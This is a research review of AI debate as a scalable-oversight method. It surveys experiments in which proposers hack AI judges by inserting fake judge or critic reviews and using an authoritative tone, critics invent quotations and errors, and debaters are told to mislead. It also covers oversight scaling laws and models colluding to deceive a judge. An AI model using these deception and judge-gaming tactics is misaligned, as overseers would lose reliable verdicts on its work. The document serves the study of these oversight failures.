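The team observed judge hacking in the baseline, where rewards rose while accuracy fell. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the proposer's solutions contained commentary presented as a review by the judge or the critic. The proposer also relied on an authoritative tone and unjustified shortcuts. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and increasingly repeated the proposer's steps.

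In one of the problems, a boss puts nine letters, numbered in order, on top of a secretary's pile at various times during the day. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time, and has finished letter 8 by lunch. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The proposer reasoned that any combination of letters 1 to 7 could still be in the pile, and that letter 9 would then arrive and be typed first, giving 2⁷, or 128, orders.

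But the secretary may have finished letter 9 before lunch, or may receive it in the afternoon after typing some of the others. If *k* other letters remain in the pile, there are *k* + 2 possible orders rather than one, and summing over all possible sets of remaining letters gives 704. The solution included repeated claims that its logic was sound, and the judge restated the argument and accepted it.

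In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on grade-school mathematics problems, rewarding each model according to its own verdicts on its answers, with no critic. The answer format left no room for step-by-step reasoning, which kept accuracy low. In the main experiment, with a 4-billion-parameter model, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The acceptance rate did not rise in this way when Zhou rewarded agreement with the answer key instead, so the increase came from training on the judge's verdicts.

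A short calculation limits how far a judge can overestimate a model. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *f* the rate at which the judge accepts wrong answers, and *r* the rate at which it rejects correct ones. The judge accepts a share *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*f* of all answers. Subtracting *a* gives the overestimate:

(1 − *a*)*f* − *a* × *r*

The gap cannot exceed 1 − *a*, where *a* is the model's accuracy. At 20% accuracy the limit is 80 points, and Zhou measured a gap of 74. When the model could reason step by step, its accuracy before training was 84%, so the limit was 16 points, and the measured gap was 9. A model training alone can therefore mislead the judge most on problems the model usually gets wrong.

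Neither a stronger judge nor a panel of judges fixed this. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge accepted 77% of the wrong answers, although the policy had never trained against it. A panel of judges from three model families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, still accepted 65% of them on average. The theory of judge errors predicts this when the judges on a panel share a weakness.

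One change that did work was requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposer's. The judge then accepted only 1% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was simply told to recompute the answer. But this judge could solve 93% of the problems. On harder programming problems, where the smallest judge usually got its own solution wrong, the same rule slightly increased that judge's overestimate. The rule is therefore least useful when the judge cannot solve the problem, which is the case scalable oversight is meant for.

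When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, a model rewarded from the answer key did much better on the training problems than on new ones. The gap was much smaller for models trained on the judge's verdicts. They think this is because mathematical skills tend to be specific to a type of problem, while a judge's weaknesses may be the same on all of them. If so, there is another reason to worry about judge hacking, since a model could learn a trick from a few problems and use it on any problem.

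### How much the critic helped

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as closely linked to the truth as at the start for much longer than in the baseline. The proposer's accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
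| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate gained 2.11 points over the baseline (74.74 − 72.63), and the answer key gained 4.67 (77.30 − 72.63). Debate therefore recovered 45% (2.11 / 4.67) of the gap between the baseline and the answer key.

This percentage is imprecise because both differences are small. It would be 23% if debate's true peak were at the lower end of its interval, or 66% if the answer key's were instead. The answer-key figure also comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is higher than the baseline's, but warn that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

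Comparing peaks also leaves out the main practical advantage, which is stable accuracy. Without an answer key, a developer would not know when to stop training the baseline and could easily train past its peak. Kenton and colleagues consider the stable accuracy more important than the two extra points.

However, the judge did not become more accurate, whereas judges in the studies by Khan and colleagues and by Arnesen and colleagues did with stronger debaters. The benefit was that the judge stayed about as reliable as before instead of becoming less so.

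One published debate shows the critic working as intended. The problem asked for the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers that satisfy a given equation. The proposer answered about 15.86, but the true minimum is about 15.97. The proposer had found a condition that the numbers must meet and wrongly assumed that meeting it was enough. The critic replied in fewer than 100 words that no three positive numbers produce the value the proposer had used. The judge worked through the algebra and ruled against the proposer.

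To see when each role stopped improving, the team matched proposers and critics saved at different points in training. The proposer improved against a given critic until about 40% of the way through training, while the critic stopped improving at about 25%. The team saw no clear sign of the cycling that Irving and colleagues had feared, in which agents that become honest lose the ability to catch lies.

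Critics instructed to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions ended up behaving the same way as critics instructed to give the strongest evidence against every solution. Critics often conceded early in training but rarely did later. Training also led a proposer instructed to give wrong answers to solve the problems correctly, but in tests with an even weaker judge, a critic instructed to mislead still invented errors.

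### A weaker judge and an extra round

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The judge could no longer solve most problems itself and had to depend on the debate.

The weaker judge's verdicts became unreliable fastest when there was no critic. Adding a critic slowed the decline, and letting the proposer reply to the critic slowed it further. The proposer's accuracy was lowest without a critic, higher with one, and highest when the proposer could also reply. With the reply, it nearly matched the accuracy of a proposer trained with the standard judge and a critic but no reply.

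The weakened judge with a reply was less accurate throughout than the standard judge without one, but its accuracy fell at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this rate may matter more for the final result than the judge's starting accuracy. This fits the earlier arithmetic, since a mediocre judge can still reward correct solutions more than wrong ones. Lower starting accuracy made training slower, though.

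The transcripts suggest why the proposer's reply helped. When the critic had the last word, it learned to invent quotations from the solution or falsely claim that the proposer had misread the problem, and the weakened judge often believed it. Once the proposer could answer, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. The proposer's replies became accusatory and emphatic, though, so the extra round improved the proposer's solutions without making the debate more honest.

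With the standard judge, the reply made no difference, because the judge was already holding up with a critic alone.

### When nothing limits the critic

These results depended on the word limits. In preliminary experiments without them, critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem. In the post about the study, Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The judge was biased toward long critiques, as Khan and colleagues' judge was toward long arguments.

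A critic that always wins also stops the proposer from learning to prefer correct solutions, because the judge rejects every solution, so correct and wrong ones both earn zero. The critic has the advantage of moving second. It can adapt its attack to a finished solution, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible attack.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that, with current models and protocols, debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players. This conclusion is as important as their positive result, since debate prevented the proposer from hacking the judge only after the team had stopped the critic from doing so.

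Word limits did not entirely stop critics from making superficial attempts to impress the judge or objecting to minor ambiguities in the wording of problems. These objections sometimes earned part of the reward but rarely won a majority of the eight verdicts. With a 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, although the proposer's accuracy stayed stable.

Some errors take more than 150 words to explain, so the limits also prevent a critic from helping the judge with those errors. The right limit probably depends on the judge and the task, so developers would have to find it by trial and error. Without an answer key, they could easily notice a critic that wins nearly every time, but not one that wins slightly too often.

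Kenton and colleagues trained the critic with the answer key, on solutions from a fixed proposer, to see whether it would improve. It learned reasonably well when rewarded for classifying solutions as correct or incorrect, but only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the true verdict. A critic that can recognize a wrong solution can therefore still fail to persuade the judge. They suspect that the judge was too inconsistent for the critic to learn much from, or that it changed its verdict too rarely.

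The rules may add to this difficulty, because the judge has to decide whether the final answer is correct, not whether the reasoning is sound. Even if the critic exposes a flaw in the reasoning, the answer could still be right, and the judge may have to solve the problem to find out. This removes some of debate's theoretical advantage, which is that the judge only has to check one small step.

Simpler changes to the baseline did not work either. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one sped up hacking. Requiring the proposer to write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and hacking eventually became worse than in the baseline.

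### When the judge rejects correct solutions

Kenton and colleagues also discuss a concurrent experiment in which the proposer improved but the critic increasingly hacked the judge. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, and they worked on the harder levels of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The judge was either Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, or the Qwen model itself. The researchers compared training on the answer key, training on the judge's verdicts alone, and two kinds of debate. The critic spoke once in the shorter kind, and the longer kind added a reply from the proposer and a final statement from the critic.

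With the Llama judge, proposer accuracy rose in every version. The debate version finished between the version without a critic and the one with the answer key, as the researchers had hoped. With the stronger judge, the versions were hard to tell apart because that judge could classify solutions almost perfectly from the start.

In the longer debates with the Llama judge, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The same happened with the Qwen judge, but more slowly and to a lesser degree. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in severe language. In the longer debates, it first agreed with the proposer, then reversed itself in its final statement, when the proposer could no longer answer.

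The proposer could still improve because its reward depended on how its solutions compared with one another. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, and the proposer is right 90% of the time. The judge then gives the right verdict on only about 19% of the solutions, but a correct solution still receives five times as much reward on average as a wrong one. If the judge rejected everything, as in Kenton and colleagues' debates without word limits, the proposer would have no incentive to produce correct solutions.

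This is the opposite of the error that Zhou observed. A proposer training alone benefits when the judge accepts wrong solutions, whereas a critic benefits when the judge rejects correct ones. Elasky and colleagues argued that rejecting correct solutions is less harmful in training, but a judge that rejects most of them could not be trusted to give verdicts afterward.

The evidence is preliminary. The researchers report results from a single random seed, worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the version without a critic, and had no control with a fixed critic. They suggest penalizing the critic for objections the proposer can show are spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They had not yet shown that either change would produce a robust protocol.

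### Whether the critic has to improve

If a critic helps, it might need to be trained against the proposer, or a fixed one might be enough. Arcadia Alignment studied this question by using best-of-N sampling to imitate training. It generated replies for both sides, whereas Khan and colleagues had used a placeholder for the opponent's reply when selecting arguments.

For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, at a cost of about $500 per question. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, scored every combination by the probability it gave to the solution being correct. The team then calculated the outcome for different amounts of optimization:

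1. To optimize the critic, they gave each solution its expected score against the most damaging of *m* critiques picked at random.
2. To optimize the proposer, they picked *n* solutions at random and kept the one with the highest score from step 1.
3. They checked how often the solution they kept was actually correct.

The calculation can reuse the same samples for every value of *n*. In a pool of 50 solutions ranked from worst to best, the chance that the solution in position *j* is the best of *n* is (*j*/50)^*n* − ((*j* − 1)/50)^*n*. For *n* = 10, the top solution has an 18% chance of being selected. Raising only *n* corresponds to training a proposer against a critic that never adapts, and raising both *n* and *m* corresponds to self-play.

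The team used 28 questions from programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. They chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 solved in more than 5% and at most 60% of attempts, to leave room for improvement.

Without a critic, optimizing the proposer lowered its accuracy on the programming problems while the judge's approval rose. On the puzzles, it raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on the programming problems and the proofs. A reply from the proposer helped further on the programming problems and puzzles, but reduced accuracy on the proofs. The gains on the programming problems and puzzles were larger than those from letting the proposer reason for longer.

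Optimizing the critic or the replies, by contrast, made no detectable difference to average accuracy. A critic with good instructions seemed to be enough.

Results varied somewhat between questions around this average. Optimizing the critic did help on five of the ten programming problems, where the more persuasive critiques gave a specific input on which the program failed. It reduced accuracy on one problem where even the best critiques contained no such input.

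A winning critique can reach the right verdict through a wrong calculation. In one example, a program used an incorrect formula for the average number of moves a random walker needs to visit every point in a network. For three points in a row, with the walker starting in the middle, the formula gives 6, but the true figure is 5. One critique also calculated 6, so it found no error, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. Another critique calculated 4, and the judge's estimate fell to 0. The second critique was right that the formula fails on this input, but its own arithmetic was wrong, and the judge either missed that error or disregarded it.

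The null result could have several causes other than critic training being unnecessary. The calculations represented the unoptimized critic by an average over 50 critiques, which gives a much steadier signal than the single critique in an ordinary debate. A follow-up analysis found that averaging accounted for most of the benefit of extra critiques, and that picking the most damaging ones added little except in programming debates with replies. Accuracy on some tasks was also close to its maximum, and the estimates became noisier as optimization increased.

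Best-of-N sampling also selects a sample separately for each question, so it cannot reproduce what Kenton and colleagues observed, a proposer learning one trick that works on every question. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limitation and suggests that a trained critic may become useful only once the proposer has learned to exploit a fixed one.

In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues trained the proposer with a fixed critic, and the results were similar to or worse than the baseline without a critic. They concluded that training the proposer and critic together was essential, but they give few details of these runs. No one has yet compared fixed and trained critics on the same task over a full training run.

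### Why the studies disagree

The training experiments on mathematics differed in how much the models still had to learn. Kenton and colleagues think that the Qwen model had largely mastered the MATH problems before training began, and that this is why the researchers limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens. A proposer that is usually right has few wrong solutions for the judge to accept, so training without a critic can do little harm. But a critic has many correct solutions to attack. In Zhou's formula, if the proposer is 90% accurate, the judge can overestimate its accuracy by at most 10 points but underestimate it by up to 90. An easy task may therefore hide the benefit of a critic and increase the harm it can do.

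The models and the training methods also differed. Kenton and colleagues used more capable debaters and updated all of the model's parameters, and their judge could solve two thirds of the problems itself. Intimidation probably worked better on Llama 3.1 8B. Small models may not learn the game at all, as in Guan and Hou's experiment, where the prover hardly changed during training. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge and changed nothing else, hacking became faster, which supports the idea that the judge's ability matters.

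Of the differences that might explain the hacking, the length limit has the most direct evidence behind it. A critic in the MATH experiment could write up to 768 tokens, or roughly 500 words, several times the loosest limit in Kenton and colleagues' main runs. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs without a limit, the critic ended up winning nearly every time. The critic spoke last in both kinds of MATH debate, but it also did so in Kenton and colleagues' main runs, so speaking last does not always lead to hacking. It may be more dangerous when the judge is weak and the critiques are long.

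These explanations remain partly conjecture because no study varied task difficulty, model size and the length limit separately. All the experiments used problems whose answers a program can check. For tasks without such answers, Kenton and colleagues propose training small models against a small judge and using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, in place of known answers. That would show whether the small judge stayed accurate, if the powerful judge did not share its weaknesses.

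## How hard the dishonest debaters were trying to deceive

Most of the debaters in these experiments were models whose earlier training had rewarded honesty. In most experiments, the debater with the correct answer had the advantage. This may be because false claims are hard to defend against a capable opponent, which is the assumption behind debate. It may also be because the models were reluctant to defend false claims or had little practice at it. A model that set out to deceive its judge would still have the difficulty of defending false claims against a capable opponent, but not the reluctance or lack of practice.

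### Debaters that give up

When Khan and colleagues gave a model the wrong answer to defend, it often conceded. The problem was worst on benchmarks such as MMLU, where the model had to construct a faulty solution. Sometimes it did so and then pointed out its own error. Rewriting the instructions did not solve the problem, which was one reason the team chose QuALITY. The long stories in that dataset contain quotations that seem to support the tempting wrong answer, so models seldom refused to argue for it.

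Models assigned the wrong answer still sometimes conceded. A small wording change in the consultant's instructions led to concessions on an extra 3% of questions. Critique-and-refinement also made concessions more common, because the critic could ask for improvements that a debater with the wrong answer could not make. The team responded by repeating the assigned answer, telling the debater not to concede, and letting it ignore criticisms that would undermine its case. Claude 2.1 occasionally refused on ethical grounds to revise an argument, so the team used the original version.

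Open concessions at this rate could not have produced the main result. Suppose the debater with the wrong answer concedes on a share *q* of the questions, the judge gets all of those right, and its accuracy on the rest is *a*. The measured accuracy is then

*q* + (1 − *q*)*a*

If the measured accuracy is 76% and the debater concedes on 3% of questions (*q*), the judge's accuracy on the rest (*a*) is about 75%. The debater would have to concede on 52% of all questions for the judge to be guessing on the rest. Less obvious forms of reluctance are harder to count. For example, a debater might keep arguing but never try the misleading reading of a quotation that would have persuaded the judge.

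The problem persists with newer models. In their 2026 experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, Carro and colleagues worried that two debaters trained to be truthful would drift toward the same position in different words, so they required each debater to keep to one consistent account. In the debates about supersonic passenger aircraft, for example, the debater with the false statement had to argue throughout as if such aircraft had never existed. This rule keeps the debaters' positions distinct, but it doesn't make either debater try harder.

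### What the 2024 results suggest about reluctance

Both large 2024 studies warned about this problem. Khan and colleagues wrote that because their models tended to be honest, it was unclear whether debate would work with deceptive ones. Kenton and colleagues noted that debate is meant to encourage honesty, and that debaters already trained to be honest may argue poorly for wrong answers. They suggested repeating their study with helpful-only models, which developers train to follow instructions but not to be honest or to avoid harm. Khan and colleagues expected such models to debate better on the benchmarks where their own models kept conceding.

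Kenton and colleagues found that the correct side had a larger advantage on tasks without a passage, which resemble the tasks where Khan and colleagues saw the most concessions. This fits the concern that debaters were reluctant to argue for wrong answers. But the judge could often work out the answers to these tasks itself. Kenton and colleagues also generally picked the wrong answer at random, whereas Khan and colleagues used the most tempting one. Either factor could have increased the correct side's advantage even if the debaters were not reluctant.

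In consultancy, best-of-N sampling helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for correct ones, which seems to be more direct evidence that the model had an unused ability to mislead. Sampling doesn't train the model, so it must already have been able to write persuasive arguments for wrong answers, even though it seldom did. However, arguments for correct answers often had little room to improve, so the wrong side would have gained more even if the model had been equally willing to defend both answers.

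The debate results give some evidence that reluctance to deceive doesn't fully explain the judge's accuracy. The scoring model should give concessions some of its lowest scores, so choosing the best of 16 arguments discards almost all concessions. If concessions had been making the judge accurate, its accuracy should have fallen as *N* increased, but it rose, at least for Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. A strong aversion to some kinds of deception could still have survived, because 16 attempts will seldom include an argument that the model almost never writes.

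The comparison between different models is more vulnerable because ratings in the tournament depended mostly on the underlying model, and models from different developers and generations have had different honesty training. A model that argues better and has also been trained more strongly against lying would have a larger correct-answer advantage, partly because of its skill and partly because of that training.

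Human debaters help test whether the correct side's advantage depends on honesty training, because they have had none. In Michael and colleagues' experiments, dishonest human consultants fooled judges far more often than GPT-4 did, yet judges were right in 84% of the human debates. The correct side can therefore have an advantage without such training, at least in disputes about a story.

### Why a wrong answer is not always a lie

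Experimenters create dishonest debaters by assigning them answers to defend. Arnesen and colleagues describe this as engineering misalignment, by forcing models to argue for the right answer exactly half the time. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, object that lying requires believing that the statement is false. By this definition, a debater is lying if it defends a correct answer it disbelieves. A debater that believes its wrong answer isn't lying, and it can argue as effectively as an honest opponent would.

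In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, the debater defending the wrong answer would have given that answer anyway on 12 to 29% of questions, depending on the type of task.

In the same study, judges were less accurate when a consultant had chosen its wrong answer than when the experimenters had assigned one, but for correct answers this made little difference. This could mean that models argue better for wrong answers they believe. Kenton and colleagues prefer the explanation that the questions a model gets wrong by itself are harder than average, so the judge is more likely to get them wrong too.

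Assigning answers to debaters also takes away choices that a deceptive model would have. Such a model would pick its own falsehood and could pick one that the judge would struggle to check. In the 2018 digit experiment, the classifier was much less accurate when the liar did not have to commit to a wrong digit in advance. Khan and colleagues gave both debaters the same instructions and did not tell either one that its answer was wrong, partly because models conceded more often when told. Their debates were therefore close to a classroom exercise, in which everyone knows that one side has the wrong answer.

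### When models argue against their own beliefs

Carro and colleagues used questions with no agreed answer to separate belief from correctness. They collected 300 moral dilemmas and contested opinion questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question five times and took each model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any that a model answered inconsistently, which left 145.

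Every pair of models debated each of these questions with the sides swapped, so each model argued both for and against its own belief. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. All four debaters had higher ratings when they defended what they believed, and the same was true in consultancy. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

A different comparison suggested the opposite. GPT-5-chat read pairs of arguments written by the same model on the same question, one matching the model's belief and one opposing it, without being told which was which. For all four debaters, it more often chose the argument against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to cite more evidence and attack the opponent more. Carro and colleagues point out that lying takes people more mental effort and often leads to longer,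 more elaborate stories, but they don't know whether anything similar happens in language models.

The judge's own opinions may explain both results. In the main format, Haiku gave 24 verdicts on each question and chose the same position in 84.5% of them on average, regardless of who was arguing. Carro and colleagues infer that its prior beliefs played a substantial part. If Haiku shared most of the debaters' moral views, debaters would win more often when defending their own beliefs, even if they argued equally well for both sides.

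On this reading, the models were not holding back. If honesty training had made them argue halfheartedly against their beliefs, those arguments should have looked worse to GPT-5-chat, not better. In some debates and consultancies, the researchers also let the models choose which side to defend. The models frequently chose to argue against their beliefs after reading a description of a judge whose character suggested that it would disagree with them, but they rarely did so when they were given no description.

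This evidence is a limited test of deception because defending a moral position one does not hold is ordinary advocacy and rarely requires inventing facts. Honesty training may discourage false statements about a story much more than one-sided moral arguments. Carro and colleagues also consider their measure of belief relatively weak and the gap in ability between debaters and judge quite small. Without correct answers to compare against, they could not measure judge accuracy.

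### Telling the players to mislead

In their 2026 training experiments on mathematics, Kenton and colleagues tried to create dishonest players directly by telling the proposer to give a wrong final answer. In some runs they also told the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict by defending wrong solutions and attacking correct ones. The judge received its usual instructions.

At first, the proposer instructed to mislead made unexplained leaps or gave a final answer that its own analysis did not support. It sometimes revealed its instruction, writing at one point, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." Its accuracy began far below that of a normally instructed proposer. As training went on, it stopped following the instruction, and its peak accuracy came close to that of the ordinary runs with the same protocol. By then its solutions looked no different from those of a normally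 instructed proposer.

This happened with and without a critic, so undoing the prompt's effect did not require an opponent. It was probably easier to win the judge's approval by solving the problem than by defending a deliberate mistake. With the standard judge, the critic kept the verdicts reliable for longer, as it did in the main runs.

With the weakened judge and no critic, the proposer told to mislead first became more accurate and then began hacking the judge, though more slowly than a proposer with ordinary instructions. Kenton and colleagues think it spent roughly the first 20% of training learning to ignore the prompt. By then its rewards were already high, which left less to gain from hacking.

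Kenton and colleagues told the critic to mislead in the runs with the weakened judge, but not in their other runs. It remained deceptive. Early on, it was vague and often missed glaring errors or conceded that flawed mathematics was correct. Later it invented arithmetic mistakes, bluffed, and persuaded the judge that sound solutions had flaws. The judge's verdicts were less reliable than with a normally instructed critic, but the proposer's accuracy improved about as much.

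The rewards explain why the two players ended up so different. A proposer that followed its instruction lost reward whenever the judge noticed the wrong answer. The critic earned more whenever the judge rejected a solution, so for correct solutions its instruction and its reward both favored false accusations. Training did not discourage those accusations as long as the judge believed them, because training to win favors honesty only when honesty is the better way to persuade the judge. Critics with ordinary instructions also invented quotations with this judge, so the prompt was not the only cause.

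Kenton and colleagues call this "a relatively mild stress test" and leave learned misbehavior to later work. The model had no reason to mislead anyone except one instruction in its prompt, which it only had to learn to ignore. The instruction was also crude because it called for a wrong answer to every problem, even when the judge would easily notice. A model that had learned to deceive could solve most problems correctly and mislead the judge only where it expected to succeed. Its reward would stay high, so training would reinforce the deception. Such a model might also behave well throughout training and differently afterward.

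Kenton and colleagues note in their post that debate depends on both debaters trying as hard as they can to win. If the debaters cooperate to mislead the judge, the debate gives no signal about which answer is correct.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive test would compare two versions of the same model, one with the usual honesty training and one trained only to be helpful. Researchers would train each version to win debates, with equal training in arguing for correct and wrong answers, and save copies along the way. They would then measure the correct-answer advantage of every copy, using the answer key only for this measurement. They should also record which answer the model gives unprompted, to separate sincere mistakes from deliberate ones.

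If both versions had the same advantage at the same overall rating, honesty training would not explain the earlier results. If the helpful-only version had a smaller advantage, the difference would show how much the judge's accuracy had depended on the honesty-trained version's reluctance to deceive. For example, an advantage of 200 points for the honesty-trained version and 100 for the helpful-only version would mean judge accuracies of 76% and 64%. The most worrying result would be a helpful-only version whose advantage shrank as its rating rose, because judges would become less accurate as the debaters improved.

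The debaters would have to span a wide range of skill. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, the best-of-16 versions of GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo were only about 200 rating points apart. A dishonest strategy that takes long training to discover would not appear within such a range. Michael and colleagues similarly argue for putting more optimization pressure on debaters, so that the dishonest ones can find winning strategies if any exist.

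The closest existing experiment is the self-play training by Arnesen and colleagues, which rewarded debaters for winning from either side, so conceding lowered their reward. Judge accuracy still rose by four points. In the 2026 mathematics experiments, critics conceded often at the start of training and rarely by the end, which suggests that training to win quickly stops models from conceding. Reluctance to deceive is therefore probably a bigger problem for tests of untrained debaters than for experiments that train them. But Arnesen and colleagues trained one small model for two rounds and did not compare it with a helpful-only version.

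Khan and colleagues had hoped to train stronger debaters, but the model they fine-tuned, GPT-3.5-Turbo, could not write compelling debates or follow intricate instructions. Current models should be able to do both.

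## What the results say about debaters far more capable than the judge

Training a helpful-only model to win debates would make it less reluctant to deceive, but it would still be no more capable than today's models. Researchers proposed debate for systems that understand much more than their judges, and no experiment can include such a system yet. Any conclusion about one is an extrapolation from the models tested so far.

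### The range the experiments cover

In the reading-comprehension studies, the judge was usually at least as capable as the debaters. In Khan and colleagues' main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo judged debates between copies of itself, and in Arnesen and colleagues' study it judged debaters with only 8 billion parameters. The judge's one disadvantage was that it had not read the story.

Later studies used judges weaker than the debaters, but the gaps were mostly modest. In the 2026 mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge could solve about 67% of the problems, and the model trained with debate reached about 75%. Elasky and colleagues tested a much wider gap on visual puzzles, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. Debate helped that judge, which is the best evidence so far that a large gap in problem-solving ability does not by itself make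 debate fail.

Elasky and colleagues published their study in May 2026, so their debaters are at least six months older than the strongest public models of December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. No published debate experiment seems to have used those newer models.

### Why a rising line may not keep rising

Suppose experimenters test debaters with overall ratings from 0 to 200, about the spread in Khan and colleagues' tournament. The correct-answer advantage *g* is 100 points for the weakest debater and 175 for the strongest. A straight line fits these results:

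*g* = 100 + 0.375*r*

where *r* is the overall rating. So does a curve that levels off and then turns down:

*g* = 100 + 0.5*r* − *r*²/1600

The table converts both into judge accuracy in self-play. Only the first three rows fall within the tested range.

| Overall rating | Advantage, straight line | Judge accuracy | Advantage, curve | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 64% | 100 | 64% |
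| 100 | 138 | 69% | 144 | 70% |
| 200 | 175 | 73% | 175 | 73% |
| 400 | 250 | 81% | 200 | 76% |
| 600 | 325 | 87% | 175 | 73% |
| 800 | 400 | 91% | 100 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 475 | 94% | −25 | 46% |

Within the tested range, the two predictions differ by less than one percentage point. Khan and colleagues measured each debater's accuracy on 400 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 4.5 points. Shrinking that margin to the size of the difference would take roughly 14,000 questions per debater.

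Win rates would not reveal the reversal either, because both sides become more persuasive throughout. On the curve, as the overall rating goes from 400 to 1,000, the honest side's rating rises from 500 to about 988 and the dishonest side's rises from 300 to about 1,013. By the end, the judge's accuracy is below chance.

The curve is invented, but its shape has a plausible explanation. An honest debater gains little from searching better once it has found the line in a story that settles the question, but a dishonest debater can keep learning what the judge overlooks.

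In experiments without a critic, accuracy has already risen early in training and then fallen while the judge's approval kept increasing. With a length-limited critic, Kenton and colleagues saw accuracy level off and stay there. Arcadia Alignment, which used best-of-N sampling instead of training, saw some of its curves with a critic begin to bend down at the strongest optimization it applied. The group describes this only as a possible sign of over-optimization.

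In their post about the mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues hypothesize that strong optimization against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find flaws to exploit unless something in the training process prevents it. They hope debate can prevent it. Their results support that hope as far as their training went, but don't show whether debate removes the downturn in judge accuracy or only postpones it.

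### A fitted curve for unequal players

The most explicit attempt to extrapolate is *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, by Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues at MIT. They model oversight as a game between a Guard and a usually stronger Houdini, which tries to get past it. They estimate each model's rating in both roles from matches between all the models, and measure general ability by a model's score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models.

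The researchers expect each plot to have up to three parts. The line starts flat because a model too weak to understand the game gains nothing from a little more ability. It then rises steadily, and flattens again when the model plays as well as the game allows. Models playing a simple counting game followed this pattern. For the oversight games, the researchers kept only as many parts as the data justified.

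In debate, the judge is the Guard and the Houdini model plays both debaters, so the Houdini rating reflects how often judges err when that model argues both sides. On QuALITY, the line for judges rose while the line for debaters stayed nearly flat, and the same pattern appeared on TruthfulQA and PrOntoQA. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, both lines were mostly flat.

In these experiments, accuracy depended on the judge and stayed flat as debaters became more capable. Engels and colleagues find this promising because it suggests that a good judge may stay accurate against very persuasive debaters. But the experiments do not reproduce the rise in accuracy with more persuasive debaters that Khan and colleagues reported.

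The researchers use the fitted lines to predict how well a trusted model could oversee a much stronger one. They allow oversight to proceed in stages, in which the trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees the next. With *n* stages, each covers 1/*n* of the total gap. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each stage. They try up to 20 stages and keep the number that gives the highest overall probability.

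At a gap of 400 Arena points, where people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time, the predicted success rate for debate is 51.7%. A judge who guesses is right half the time, so this is barely better than having no oversight. The predicted rates for the other three games are much lower, at 9.4% to 13.5%, but a Guard that plays those games at random almost never wins.

The prediction is also fragile. The models' Arena scores spanned 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so a 400-point gap lies outside the data. The calculation assumes that neither line flattens beyond that range. If the judges' line flattened first, oversight would do worse than predicted, and if the debaters became better at misleading judges, its success rate could fall below 50%. Each debate dataset contributed only 20 questions. Engels and colleagues also assume that the two debaters oppose each other,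 and acknowledge that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge. The 51.7% figure is best read as a warning that oversight can be poor across a large gap even when the slopes are encouraging.

### How a superhuman debater would differ

A superhuman debater would understand more than its judge, and showing the judge more text would not remove that advantage. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a limited judge can withstand an advocate of any ability only if each check has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the advocate replies. If that chance is one half, a false claim has at most a 1 in 32 chance of surviving five checks. If the judge carries out each check correctly 95% of the time, a true claim could fail at least one of the five checks as often as 23% of the time. These figures don't depend on the advocate's skill, but for a question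 beyond the judge's understanding, perhaps nobody knows how likely a check is to expose an error.

The quotation tool in the QuALITY experiments comes close to being a check that persuasion cannot affect, because no debater, however capable, can get it to verify an invented line. Debate's clearest successes therefore come from tasks where part of the judge's evidence is protected in this way.

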